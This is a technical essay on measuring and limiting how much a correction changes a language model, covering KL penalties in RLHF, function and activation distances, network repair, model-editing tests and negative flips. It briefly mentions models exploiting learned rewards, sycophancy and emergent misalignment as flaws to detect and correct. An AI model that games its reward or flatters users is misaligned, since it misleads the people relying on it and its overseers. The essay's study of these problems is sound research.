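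Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, propose the conditioned model as the ideal target whenever a program can check answers, because it is always correct and keeps all the variety in the original's correct answers. A developer with such a program could get this model without training, by sampling from the original until an answer passes. The average number of attempts is 1/π₀(S), which equals e raised to the KL. The ln 2 nat change in the table takes two attempts on average, and Correction A, at ln 5 nats, takes five. This method takes a lot of compute when correct answers are rare, and it requires a reliable check on every answer the model gives.

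### What a penalty leaves behind

RLHF doesn't require the model to stop giving bad answers. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π₀).

Lambert derives the best possible model for this objective. Define

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

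If we substitute this into the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel, and for each prompt we are left with

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*).

Training can't change Z(x), and the KL term is smallest when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

In the example with three answers, let the reward be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let β be 0.5. The good answers are multiplied by e², or about 7.39, so the bad answer's new probability is

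0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 7.39) ≈ 0.12.

A and B end up with probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.35, still in the ratio 3 to 2, but the model gives the bad answer 12% of the time. In general, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(−1/β). If a model gives dangerous dosage advice 80% of the time, training with a β of 0.5 reduces that to 35%, and a developer who wants 1% needs a β of about 0.17.

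*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every output that the starting model could produce. The paper presents this as protection against a model that keeps repeating a few outputs, but it also means that a penalty with any positive β leaves the bad answer some probability.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the optimum approaches the conditioned model as β approaches zero, so lowering β should solve this if the network can represent the conditioned model. A real network may not be able to, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small β is then risky. Suppose the network can only become one of two models. The broad one is right 99% of the time and is 0.7 nats from the original. The narrow one always gives the same correct answer to a prompt and is 3 nats away. They score 0.99 − 0.7β and 1 −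 3β under the objective. With a β of 0.1, the broad model scores higher, 0.92 to 0.70. With any β below about 0.004, the narrow one scores higher, so optimizing the objective removes the last 1% of errors but also nearly all the variety.

Kruszewski and colleagues train directly toward the conditioned model, so they don't have to choose β. They tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. A setting in their method controls how strongly training favors accuracy over variety. Models trained with the most weight on accuracy were the most likely to prove a theorem on the first attempt, while those trained with the most weight on variety were the most likely to prove it at least once in 256 attempts.

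### How the penalty enters training

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm for RLHF. Once the reward model has scored an answer, a frozen copy of the original processes the same text, which gives the probability that the original would have assigned to each token. The software uses these to subtract a penalty from the score:

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The reverse KL is the average log ratio over the model's own answers. The penalty subtracts β from an answer's reward each time the answer's probability grows by a factor of e, and adds β each time it shrinks by that factor. Training reaches its optimum when every answer has the same adjusted score, about 0.72 in the example above.

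Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In the version that Sabbaghi and colleagues use, the KL penalty is a separate term in the training objective. For each token, the software computes u = π₀/π and adds up

u − ln u − 1.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that u − 1 − ln u averages to the reverse KL when the tokens come from the model in training. Under that condition u averages to 1, so u − 1 averages to zero and only −ln u remains. Unlike the plain log ratio, the full expression is never negative for a single token.

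Both algorithms also use *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than, say, 20% from its value in a recent copy of the model. Clipping discourages large changes in each round, but unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't keep the model near the original, because the recent copy is repeatedly replaced. Ten rounds of 20% growth multiply a probability by about six.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) builds the penalty into the loss and needs neither a reward model nor new samples. The data are pairs of answers, one that people chose (y_c) and one that they rejected (y_r). DPO assumes that the probability of choosing y_c is σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the two rewards and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The formula for the RLHF optimum lets us replace each reward with β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z cancels, and the loss is

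−ln σ( β ln( π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x) ) − β ln( π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x) ) ).

Here, the smaller β is, the more the model has to change to fit a given preference. If 90% of people prefer y_c to y_r, the odds of y_c against y_r must grow 81-fold when β is 0.5, but about 3.5 billion-fold when β is 0.1.

DPO controls the size of the change less reliably than its derivation suggests. The loss depends only on the answers in the dataset and on the gap between them. Both answers in a pair can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the freed probability can go to answers that nobody compared. If the data contain only one verdict on a pair, the loss also keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever β is. Lambert describes variants meant to reduce this overfitting by allowing for errors in the preference data.

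### Forward and reverse KL

This section has so far used reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), except in Pinsker's inequality, which holds in both directions. Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages ln(π₀/π) over the original model's answers, so it is infinite if the correction removes one of those answers entirely. For the dosage questions, where 80% of answers were dangerous, the two directions compare as follows.

| Dangerous answers after the correction | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
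|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.33 nats | 0.38 nats |
| 1% | 3.2 nats | 1.5 nats |
| 0.01% | 6.9 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 0 | infinite | 1.6 nats |

Forward KL makes a thorough correction look far larger than a partial one, while reverse KL hardly distinguishes 1% from zero. A penalty on forward KL therefore preserves more of the flaw. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derive its optimum,

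π(y|x) = β π₀(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)),

where λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with three answers, a β of 0.5 leaves the bad answer at 19%, compared with 12% under reverse KL. With a β of 0.1, the figures are 4.8% and 0.005%.

Forward KL has an advantage on prompts that don't need correcting. Suppose a correction accidentally makes a useful kind of answer fall from one in two to one in a million. Forward KL is 6.2 nats, but reverse KL is only 0.69, because it averages over the corrected model's answers, which almost never include the lost kind. When a rare answer becomes common, as with the refusals in the earlier example, reverse KL is the larger of the two. A developer could reasonably measure reverse KL on the prompts that need correcting and forward KL on the rest, where the aim is to lose nothing. Forward KL also needs answers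 only from the original model, which the developer can generate once and reuse.

InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, used a related safeguard. According to Lambert, its developers rewarded it for still assigning high probability to pretraining documents, because RLHF had lowered its scores on public language benchmarks.

Papers use the words "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so it is safer to check the formula.

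| Source | What "forward KL" means |
|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | KL(original‖fine-tuned), as here |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | KL(fine-tuned‖model before fine-tuning) |
| Kruszewski and colleagues | KL(training target‖model) |

The last row compares the model with the distribution that training aims for, not with the original model. Lambert uses the terms this way to explain that supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL. This is consistent with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting increases with forward KL, because they compare a different pair of distributions. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that a forward penalty worked much better than a reverse one, but it compared the model with a modified version of its current self, so the result provides little evidence about staying close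 to an original model.

The choice of target can matter more than the direction. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that mixes old behavior, with weight w, and new behavior, with weight 1 − w. Minimizing forward KL on new data alone drives w to zero. Minimizing reverse KL toward a target that contains the old behavior with weight α keeps it at α. It would be easy to conclude that reverse KL prevents forgetting, but only one of the two targets contains the old behavior. When the two behaviors don't overlap, the forward KL toward the mixed target includes

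α ln(α/w) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − w)),

which is also smallest at w = α. The authors' own analysis agrees that adding old examples to the training data stops the collapse under forward KL.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may favor small KL changes even when β is zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a theorem about *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written itself. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They describe each round of training as two steps:

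1. Discard the wrong answers. This conditions the current model on being correct, which is the smallest change in reverse KL that removes all errors.
2. Fit the model to the answers that remain, as closely as its design allows.

Under the theorem's assumptions, repeating these steps leads to the model with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among all the always-correct models that the design can represent. If the design can represent any set of probabilities, one round is enough, and the probabilities in the three-answer example become 0.6 and 0.4. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't tend toward this smallest change, because its examples can come from any source. If every example in the data were answer B, a perfect fit would give B all the probability, and KL(π‖π₀) would be 1.61 nats instead of 0.69.

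The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The possible models must form an exponential family, in which log probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters apart from a normalizing term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet this condition. They also assume that every model in the family gives every output some probability and that at least one model is always correct. These two assumptions conflict if wrong answers exist, because a model that gives them some probability isn't always correct. The theorem can therefore at best describe a limit that training approaches.

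The fitting step must also be exact, or have errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary training takes one small step at a time, which can change the result. Suppose each of the three answers has its own adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in tiny steps. The score of each good answer rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so A, which starts ahead, pulls further ahead. When the bad answer has fallen to 1%, A is at about 82% and B at 17%. Conditioning would keep them in the ratio 3 to 2, at about 59% and 40%. The reverse KL is 0.76 nats with training, compared with 0.64 with conditioning. If training continues long enough, B almost disappears.

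*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this pressure comes from maximizing expected reward itself, and that a KL penalty only pushes against it. The theorem is still a good reason to expect fairly small changes from on-policy training, which can reinforce only answers the model already gives. It doesn't guarantee the smallest change.

### Who still uses the penalty

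Most RLHF implementations still penalize KL divergence from a reference model, according to the September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook. The reference is usually the model that RLHF started from, though some developers use a later checkpoint.

Many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples. These recipes use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a check such as comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution. Such rewards are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. The training runs are also longer than those of RLHF, and removing the penalty lets the model explore further from its starting point.

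Limited memory can also be a reason to remove the penalty, which requires keeping a second model in memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, removed it because the two models together didn't fit on the two H100 processors available.

Dropping every KL term can make training unstable. In experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its error rate rose during training. But these models were trained from scratch, and the penalty that prevented the collapse kept each model close to a recent snapshot of itself. The result therefore supports limiting the size of each update rather than preserving an original model.

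The arguments for dropping the penalty are strongest when developers want a new skill and can check the answers automatically. Neither condition holds for correcting sycophancy. The aim is to leave most behavior alone, and no simple program can tell whether an answer flatters the user, so the reward would probably be learned, and the model might exploit it.

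## The case for changing the function or the internal representations least

A correction can change a model considerably while hardly changing the probabilities of its answers. Suppose it makes a harmful token a thousand times as likely, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and leaves the raw scores of all other tokens alone. The reverse KL is only 0.006 nats, and a developer who draws 100 samples at that position has a 90% chance of never seeing the harmful token. But the token's raw score has risen by 6.9, so the squared distance between the raw scores of the original and corrected models is about 48. Comparing raw scores can therefore reveal a harmful behavior while it is still rare.

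Squared distance between raw scores also counts changes that don't affect any probability. For example, raising the scores of all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary by 0.022 gives the same squared distance of 48. Subtracting each model's average score from its raw scores before comparing the models solves this.

A model's internal activations can show what it has learned, even when it is reading unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into related words and also added them to the model's activations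 while it wrote, which made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the model five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask fifty questions but had no access to activations.

Corrections are often narrow too, so they may leave similar traces. Broad chat training left few or none, and mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. The 39% describes what an agent could learn from sampled answers, though, and KL might have done better. Undoing the activation change in two of the models lowered their loss on ordinary text, so the change had affected output probabilities there, and KL on the same text would have detected it. But KL wouldn't have shown that the model had learned about cakes.

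### Distance between functions

Benjamin and colleagues write the squared function distance between two networks f and g as a weighted average over inputs:

‖f − g‖² = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)|² dμ(x).

The input measure μ sets how much each input counts, so the result depends on the choice of reference inputs as much as KL does. They found that a few hundred examples usually gave an estimate within a few percent. Squaring gives large changes more weight, but this helps with rare prompts only if the sample includes them.

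Benjamin and colleagues used this distance to follow small image classifiers during training. Three networks with different random starting weights moved steadily further apart in weight space, but their functions were almost the same at the start and changed in nearly the same way early in training. Within each run, a given weight distance meant a larger change in the function early on than later. For most of training, larger weight changes between successive passes over the data went with smaller changes in the function.

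These results weaken the case for weight distance less than they may seem to, because the ratio between the two distances became steady late in training and a correction starts from a trained model. But the networks in the experiment kept training on the same data, whereas a correction usually introduces new data. The experiment also compared outputs as probabilities, so it provides little evidence about any advantage of raw scores.

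A second experiment tested function distance as a penalty. A network learned eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Training penalized changes to the network's original outputs on 1,024 stored examples from earlier in training. The network remembered the first task better than one retrained on the same examples with their labels, perhaps because the outputs contain scores for all ten digits rather than only the correct answer. The penalty also beat EWC, but it did worse than synaptic intelligence, another method that penalizes changes to important weights.

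### Penalizing changes in activations

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed a penalty called LDIFS, which stands for L2 distance in feature space. For each training input, the software runs both the original model and the one in training, and joins the activations from several layers into one long vector Φ for each model. Training then minimizes

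task loss + λ × average of ‖Φ_θ(x) − Φ_θ₀(x)‖².

They tested LDIFS on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After fine-tuning on one dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen activations for each of several other datasets, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original model's activations. When the fine-tuning data were photographs of house numbers, average accuracy on the other datasets fell by 8.7 points without a penalty, 2.1 with L2-SP, and 0.3 with LDIFS. When the fine-tuning data were photographs of cars, L2-SP did slightly better than LDIFS.

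LDIFS let the weights move further than L2-SP did but kept the activations closer to the original model's. The activations stayed close even on other datasets, although the penalty used only the fine-tuning images. That is encouraging for a developer who can't list every input that matters. Penalizing only the last layer's activations worked much less well.

The accuracy test shows that the information needed to recognize other objects was still in the activations. It doesn't show that the model would still give its original answers, because each test used a new classifier. A low penalty doesn't show this either, because the penalty doesn't measure changes in layers after the last one it covers.

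Representation distance can be misleading even within the layers it covers. In the earlier model f(x) = abx, treat bx as the internal activation. At x = 10, the (a, b) pairs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) have activations of 10 and 0.1, but both output 10. Raising b by 0.01 in the second pair changes the activation by only 0.1 but doubles the output. A defender can reasonably reply that a short fine-tuning run starts from the original model and is unlikely to rescale its activations, but the same argument supports weight distance equally well.

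Mukhoti and colleagues warn that LDIFS can also preserve the original model's biases and other undesirable behavior. The obvious fine-tuning data for a correction are examples of the flaw, so using them as reference inputs penalizes change on the inputs where the developer wants it. Later layers could still change the answer, but reference inputs outside the correction's scope may work better.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) applied LDIFS to every fifth layer of a language model. It had almost no effect on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more widely. It also hardly hindered learning. On an algebra task that swapped the meanings of the operators, the model scored 29% with LDIFS and 30% without a penalty, but 0% with a KL penalty. The LDIFS penalty may have been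 set too weak to have much effect.

### Three penalties on the same model

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, compared penalties on weights, activations and outputs. They fine-tuned several versions of CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and wanted to preserve its accuracy on less familiar images, such as sketches and paintings. Since they assumed that developers wouldn't have such images during training, they randomly distorted the training images to create substitutes x̃. Their function penalty is

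λ₁ × average of |f_θ(x̃) − f_θ₀(x̃)|².

They also added a consistency penalty, λ₂ × average of KL(f_θ(x)‖f_θ(x̃)), which discourages the new model from treating an image and its distorted copy differently. The table gives accuracy in percent for two sizes of CLIP. "Shifted" is the average over four sets of less familiar images.

| | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, shifted | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, shifted |
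|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.3 | 49.8 | 68.3 | 59.4 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 76.2 | 45.4 | 81.3 | 54.1 |
| L2-SP | 77.6 | 47.5 | 75.5 | 62.4 |
| LDIFS | 77.3 | 50.1 | 81.4 | 60.5 |
| Function and consistency penalties | 79.0 | 52.2 | 83.3 | 63.0 |

The combined method did best in every column, but not all of the gain came from penalizing function distance. On ViT-B/32, the function penalty alone brought accuracy on shifted images back to about the original model's level. Reaching 52.2% also required the consistency penalty, which doesn't measure distance from the original.

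Yuan and colleagues offer another argument for function space. They changed CLIP by steps of the same numerical size in weight, activation, raw-score and function space, and found that the function-space steps did the least damage. But the units aren't comparable, because a step of 0.0004 in function space is by definition a tiny change in the outputs, and a step of that size in weight space may change them more.

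### Patching one region

An average over reference inputs can't guarantee anything about the inputs it leaves out. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, avoid this problem for ReLU networks. Their method, REASSURE, keeps the original network and adds a patch network that outputs zero almost everywhere.

One of their examples is the network

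f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output should lie between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The repair has four steps:

1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input. Both units are on at (0.9, 0.9), and they stay on wherever x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂. In this region f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3.
2. Find a linear correction p that meets the requirement throughout the region and has the smallest possible maximum size. A linear program can do this. Here p = −f/3 works, because it multiplies the output by two thirds. Its maximum size is 1, and no correction can do better, since the output at (1, 1) has to fall from 3 to 2.
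3. Build a switch, g. For each inequality s ≥ 0 that defines the region, ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs) equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if s is below −1/γ. Add these up, subtract one less than the number of inequalities, and apply ReLU. The result is 1 inside the region and 0 beyond a thin border, which gets thinner as γ increases.
4. Add the patch, ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K), where K is at least as large as p ever gets in size. Inside the region, g = 1 and the patch equals p. Beyond the border, g = 0 and the patch is zero.

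The paper prints a different correction for this example, −½x₁ − ½x₂, but with that correction the output at (0.2, 0.4) is −0.3, which is outside the allowed range. With p = −f/3 and γ = 10, the output at (0.9, 0.9) falls to about 1.73, while the output at (0.3, 0.2), outside the region, stays at 0.4.

Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists and that it fixes every input in the region, including faulty inputs nobody has found. If γ is large enough, regions that don't touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighboring regions that met the requirement still meet it.

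REASSURE's repair is called minimal because it has the smallest maximum change in output over all inputs among networks that meet the requirement and are linear on the patched region. Such a repair can still change outputs more than necessary on average. At (0.5, 0.5), the original output of 1 is already acceptable, but the patch lowers it to 0.67. Subtracting ReLU(f(x) − 2) from the original output would also fix the flaw with a maximum change of 1, and it would leave every acceptable output unchanged. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports that REASSURE made networks perform much worse inside the repaired regions.

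### How far a patch reaches

Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier on 100 test images it had misclassified. The patches changed its outputs across the training and test data by an average of only 0.001, compared with 0.09 for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and 0.24 for fine-tuning. Test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, but the test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the whole increase. The gains from repairing 10, 20 and 50 images also match the number of repairs. The patches did very little damage but apparently fixed few, if any, other errors.

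A defender could answer that the developer should patch the whole flaw rather than a few examples. This is possible when the developer can write the flaw as a rule about a small number of input variables. In a collision-avoidance network with three inputs, Fu and Li found all 87 regions that broke a rule about turning away from approaching aircraft. Patching them all lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lowered it to 85.6%.

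For larger networks, the patch can start from a later layer, so that it applies to inputs with similar activations at that layer. This might fix more of the flaw, but it no longer guarantees that the patch affects only inputs close to the repaired ones. In a modified image classifier with about 60 million parameters, correcting the outputs for 50 photographs this way lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 66.9%. The patches added about 500,000 parameters on average.

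Fu and Li's method is harder to apply to language models. A region can need one inequality for every hidden unit, each with a coefficient for every input. Even the small digit classifier, with 512 hidden units and 784 inputs, can need about 400,000 coefficients per region before redundant inequalities are removed, which is more than its roughly 269,000 weights. Language models also use attention and other operations that aren't piecewise linear, so they generally have no exact linear regions. And "does not give dangerous advice" is a requirement on whole answers, which nobody knows how to write as linear inequalities on a model's raw scores. A developer could still add a correction that switches on only for certain activations, but Fu and Li's proofs would no longer apply.

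## The case for changing tested behavior least

People who use a model rarely care how it words an answer, as long as the answer is as good as before. In the earlier example, the model that swapped "Sure" for "Certainly" had moved by 4.5 nats, but a check on whether its answers were correct would show no change. Measuring tested behavior is attractive because the developer can decide what matters, write a check for it, and ignore the rest.

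The developer can also require change in some places and forbid it in others. The *scope* of a correction is the set of inputs on which it ought to change behavior. If b is the check, an ideal correction satisfies

b(corrected, x) = the desired result, for every x in the scope

b(corrected, x) = b(original, x), for every other x.

*Locality*, also called specificity, is the degree to which behavior outside the correction's scope stays unchanged. A developer can also compute KL or function distance outside the scope, but neither describes what should happen inside the scope. Behavioral tests can also evaluate a whole answer, such as whether it contains dangerous advice. They require only the model's answers, so outsiders who can't see the weights or probabilities can run them.

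### Testing an edited fact

Research on model editing has made these conditions precise. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as TextEdit, "a product of", and Apple. In an example from Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, an edit changes the object to Nintendo. The new fact is deliberately false, so if the model repeats it later, the edit must be the cause. Three scores give the share of cases in which an inequality holds:

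efficacy: p(new object | edited prompt) > p(old object | edited prompt)

generalization: p(new object | paraphrase) > p(old object | paraphrase)

locality: p(old object | neighboring prompt) > p(new object | neighboring prompt)

After the edit, the model should complete "TextEdit, a product of" with "Nintendo" rather than "Apple", and do the same for a rewording such as "The company behind TextEdit is". It should still complete "Macintosh File System, a product of" with "Apple". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on these three tests, 3/(1/E + 1/G + 1/L), where E is the score on the original prompt, G the score on the rewording, and L (locality) the score on the prompt whose answer should not change. The mean is low if any of the three is low, so an editor that does nothing scores badly despite its good locality.

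These tests come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the CounterFact set of 21,919 such edits and an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME finds a layer that seems to recall the fact and adds a rank-1 matrix to one of that layer's weight matrices. It uses the change that alters the layer's output least on a sample of Wikipedia text while still making the layer produce the new fact. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

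Gangadhar and Stratos showed that ordinary fine-tuning can match these specialized methods if the training data include examples for the other two tests. They added reworded prompts for generalization and random unedited facts for locality, without using any of the facts in the evaluation. The table gives results in percent after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

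| | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuning with added data | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |

The method with the highest score in the table also damaged the model's writing. Its fluency score, based on the variety of word sequences, fell from 622 to 352. Including Wikipedia text in the training raised fluency to 609 and lowered the overall score by less than two points. But a developer who ran only the three tests would not have known that the Wikipedia text was needed.

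Another problem is that the locality score measures how many answers are correct, not how many stayed the same, so an edit that breaks some answers and repairs others can look harmless. On ZsRE, a set of question-answering edits, the original GPT-J scored 27.0% and the fine-tuned model scored 35.6%. If the score measured unchanged behavior, no edited model could score higher than the original.

### What realistic tests found

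Editing methods often scored close to 100% on efficacy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried six of them on questions a model had got wrong, then asked the edited model the same questions in the ordinary way. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% correctly on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

Much of the difference arose because the usual tests gave away the answer in two ways. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The tests supplied each correct token before asking for the next, so a mistake on "Wilhelm" could not cause one on "Conrad". They also stopped the model once its output was as long as the right answer. Without that cutoff, edited models often continued past the answer. One correctly named Mary Kom as a member of India's upper house but continued "is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics", and another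 repeated Röntgen's name over and over. In an experiment on Llama-3-8b, edits made with ROME scored 95.4% when the test cut off the output and 47.8% when it didn't. For a simple kind of fine-tuning, the scores were 100% and 20.2%.

Single edits did little damage to other behavior, but a developer who corrects facts as they go out of date will make many edits. After 1,000 consecutive edits, average success was about 10% and average locality was 21.3%. The simple fine-tuning method still produced the new answer 40% of the time, while no other method exceeded 20% on any model. GRACE had perfect locality because it stores edits in a separate module, but it produced the right answer only about 2% of the time.

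Yang and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and didn't test methods that supply new facts in the prompt. Their results are still a reason to be cautious about behavioral tests, because the usual scores measured something easier than correcting the model.

Edits may also struggle to cover every wording of a fact and nothing else because a model uses different neurons for different wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for the neurons that a model uses to recall a fact. For 77% of facts in Llama-3-8b, three search methods all found that different wordings relied on largely different neurons. Erasing the neurons for one wording of such a fact gave a generalization score of 0.04 and a locality score of 0.90. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised generalization to 0.40 but lowered locality to 0.50, and it roughly doubled the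 model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

### Side effects outside the test prompts

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used the editing method ROME to make a small version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican".

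CounterFact's locality test misses both effects. Its prompts don't mention the edited subject, and it compares the probabilities of only two objects. The edit would still pass if it lowered the probability of "Apple" after "Macintosh File System, a product of" from 80% to 31% and raised that of "Nintendo" from nearly zero to 30%.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore made CounterFact+, a version of the dataset in which a statement of the edit comes before each test prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They also measured forward KL between the original and edited models' next-token probabilities, which covers every token in the vocabulary. The table shows results for GPT-J. FT-L is Zhu and colleagues' method of limiting how far each weight can move, applied here to a single layer.

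| | Locality on CounterFact | Locality on CounterFact+ | KL on CounterFact+ relative to CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 | |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.6 times |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 11 times |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 5 times |

The unedited model also does worse on the new prompts, probably because a false statement about English in the prompt makes "English" a more likely answer. Compared with the unedited model, ROME lowers locality by 0.04 on the old prompts and by 0.30 on the new ones.

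Only the ratios between the KL figures are informative, because the absolute values seem too small. The paper gives ROME's KL on the new prompts as 0.000018. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small could change the average gap between the two objects' probabilities by at most 0.006, but the gap changed by 0.23. The software may have averaged the KL terms over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing them, in which case the true figure is about 0.9 nats.

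Better prompts did more than KL to reveal the damage, although KL does register changes to words like "Vatican", which a comparison of two objects misses. The simple locality score also fell sharply once the prompts mentioned the edited subject. On the old prompts, MEMIT had the lowest KL as well as the best locality, so KL would have been falsely reassuring there too.

A later study, *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), found that when the text mentioned the edited subject, edited models wrongly gave the new object in more than half of test cases. In one of its tests of ROME, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% and the correct answer 3.3%.

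### Answers that an update breaks

Locality tests need a list of neighboring prompts, which takes work to write. A simpler method is to run both models on an ordinary test set and count *negative flips*, which are answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, divides this count by the total number of test inputs to get the negative flip rate. If we define the positive flip rate in the same way, for answers that go from wrong to right, then

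new accuracy = old accuracy − negative flip rate + positive flip rate.

Comparing two models' average accuracy shows only the difference between the rate of negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, and the rate of positive flips, where a wrong answer becomes right. If both models get 80% of questions right, as many as 20% of all the answers could be negative flips.

Every negative flip is an error by the new model, so the negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate. This makes it difficult to compare strong and weak models. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also reports the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. If the error rate is 20% and the negative flip rate is 10%, half of the new model's errors are on questions that the old model answered correctly.

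Even small updates can cause many flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in text classifiers after the slightest changes to the training process. *MUSCLE* (2024) studied updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2 and found negative flip rates above 60% in some cases, with more flips when performance improved less. Flips were especially common in summarization, which was measured with continuous scores that change with small differences in the text.

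*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Five updates to open models raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older models had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each updated model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

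These updates replaced entire models, so a narrow correction should usually break less. But *FlipGuard* (2024) reports that preference training can also cause negative flips. The paper distinguishes these flips, which occur when the task stays the same, from forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new tasks.

Sheng and Lu also tested whether KL on a question helps predict a negative flip on that question. On multiple-choice questions, the best predictor was the new model's own confidence. Changes in likelihood and KL added information most often on code and harder mathematics, but no measure was best for every update. KL is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answers. However, their flip counts compare only one answer per question, built from each model's most probable tokens, so they would probably miss the extra refusals of Correction B in the earlier example.

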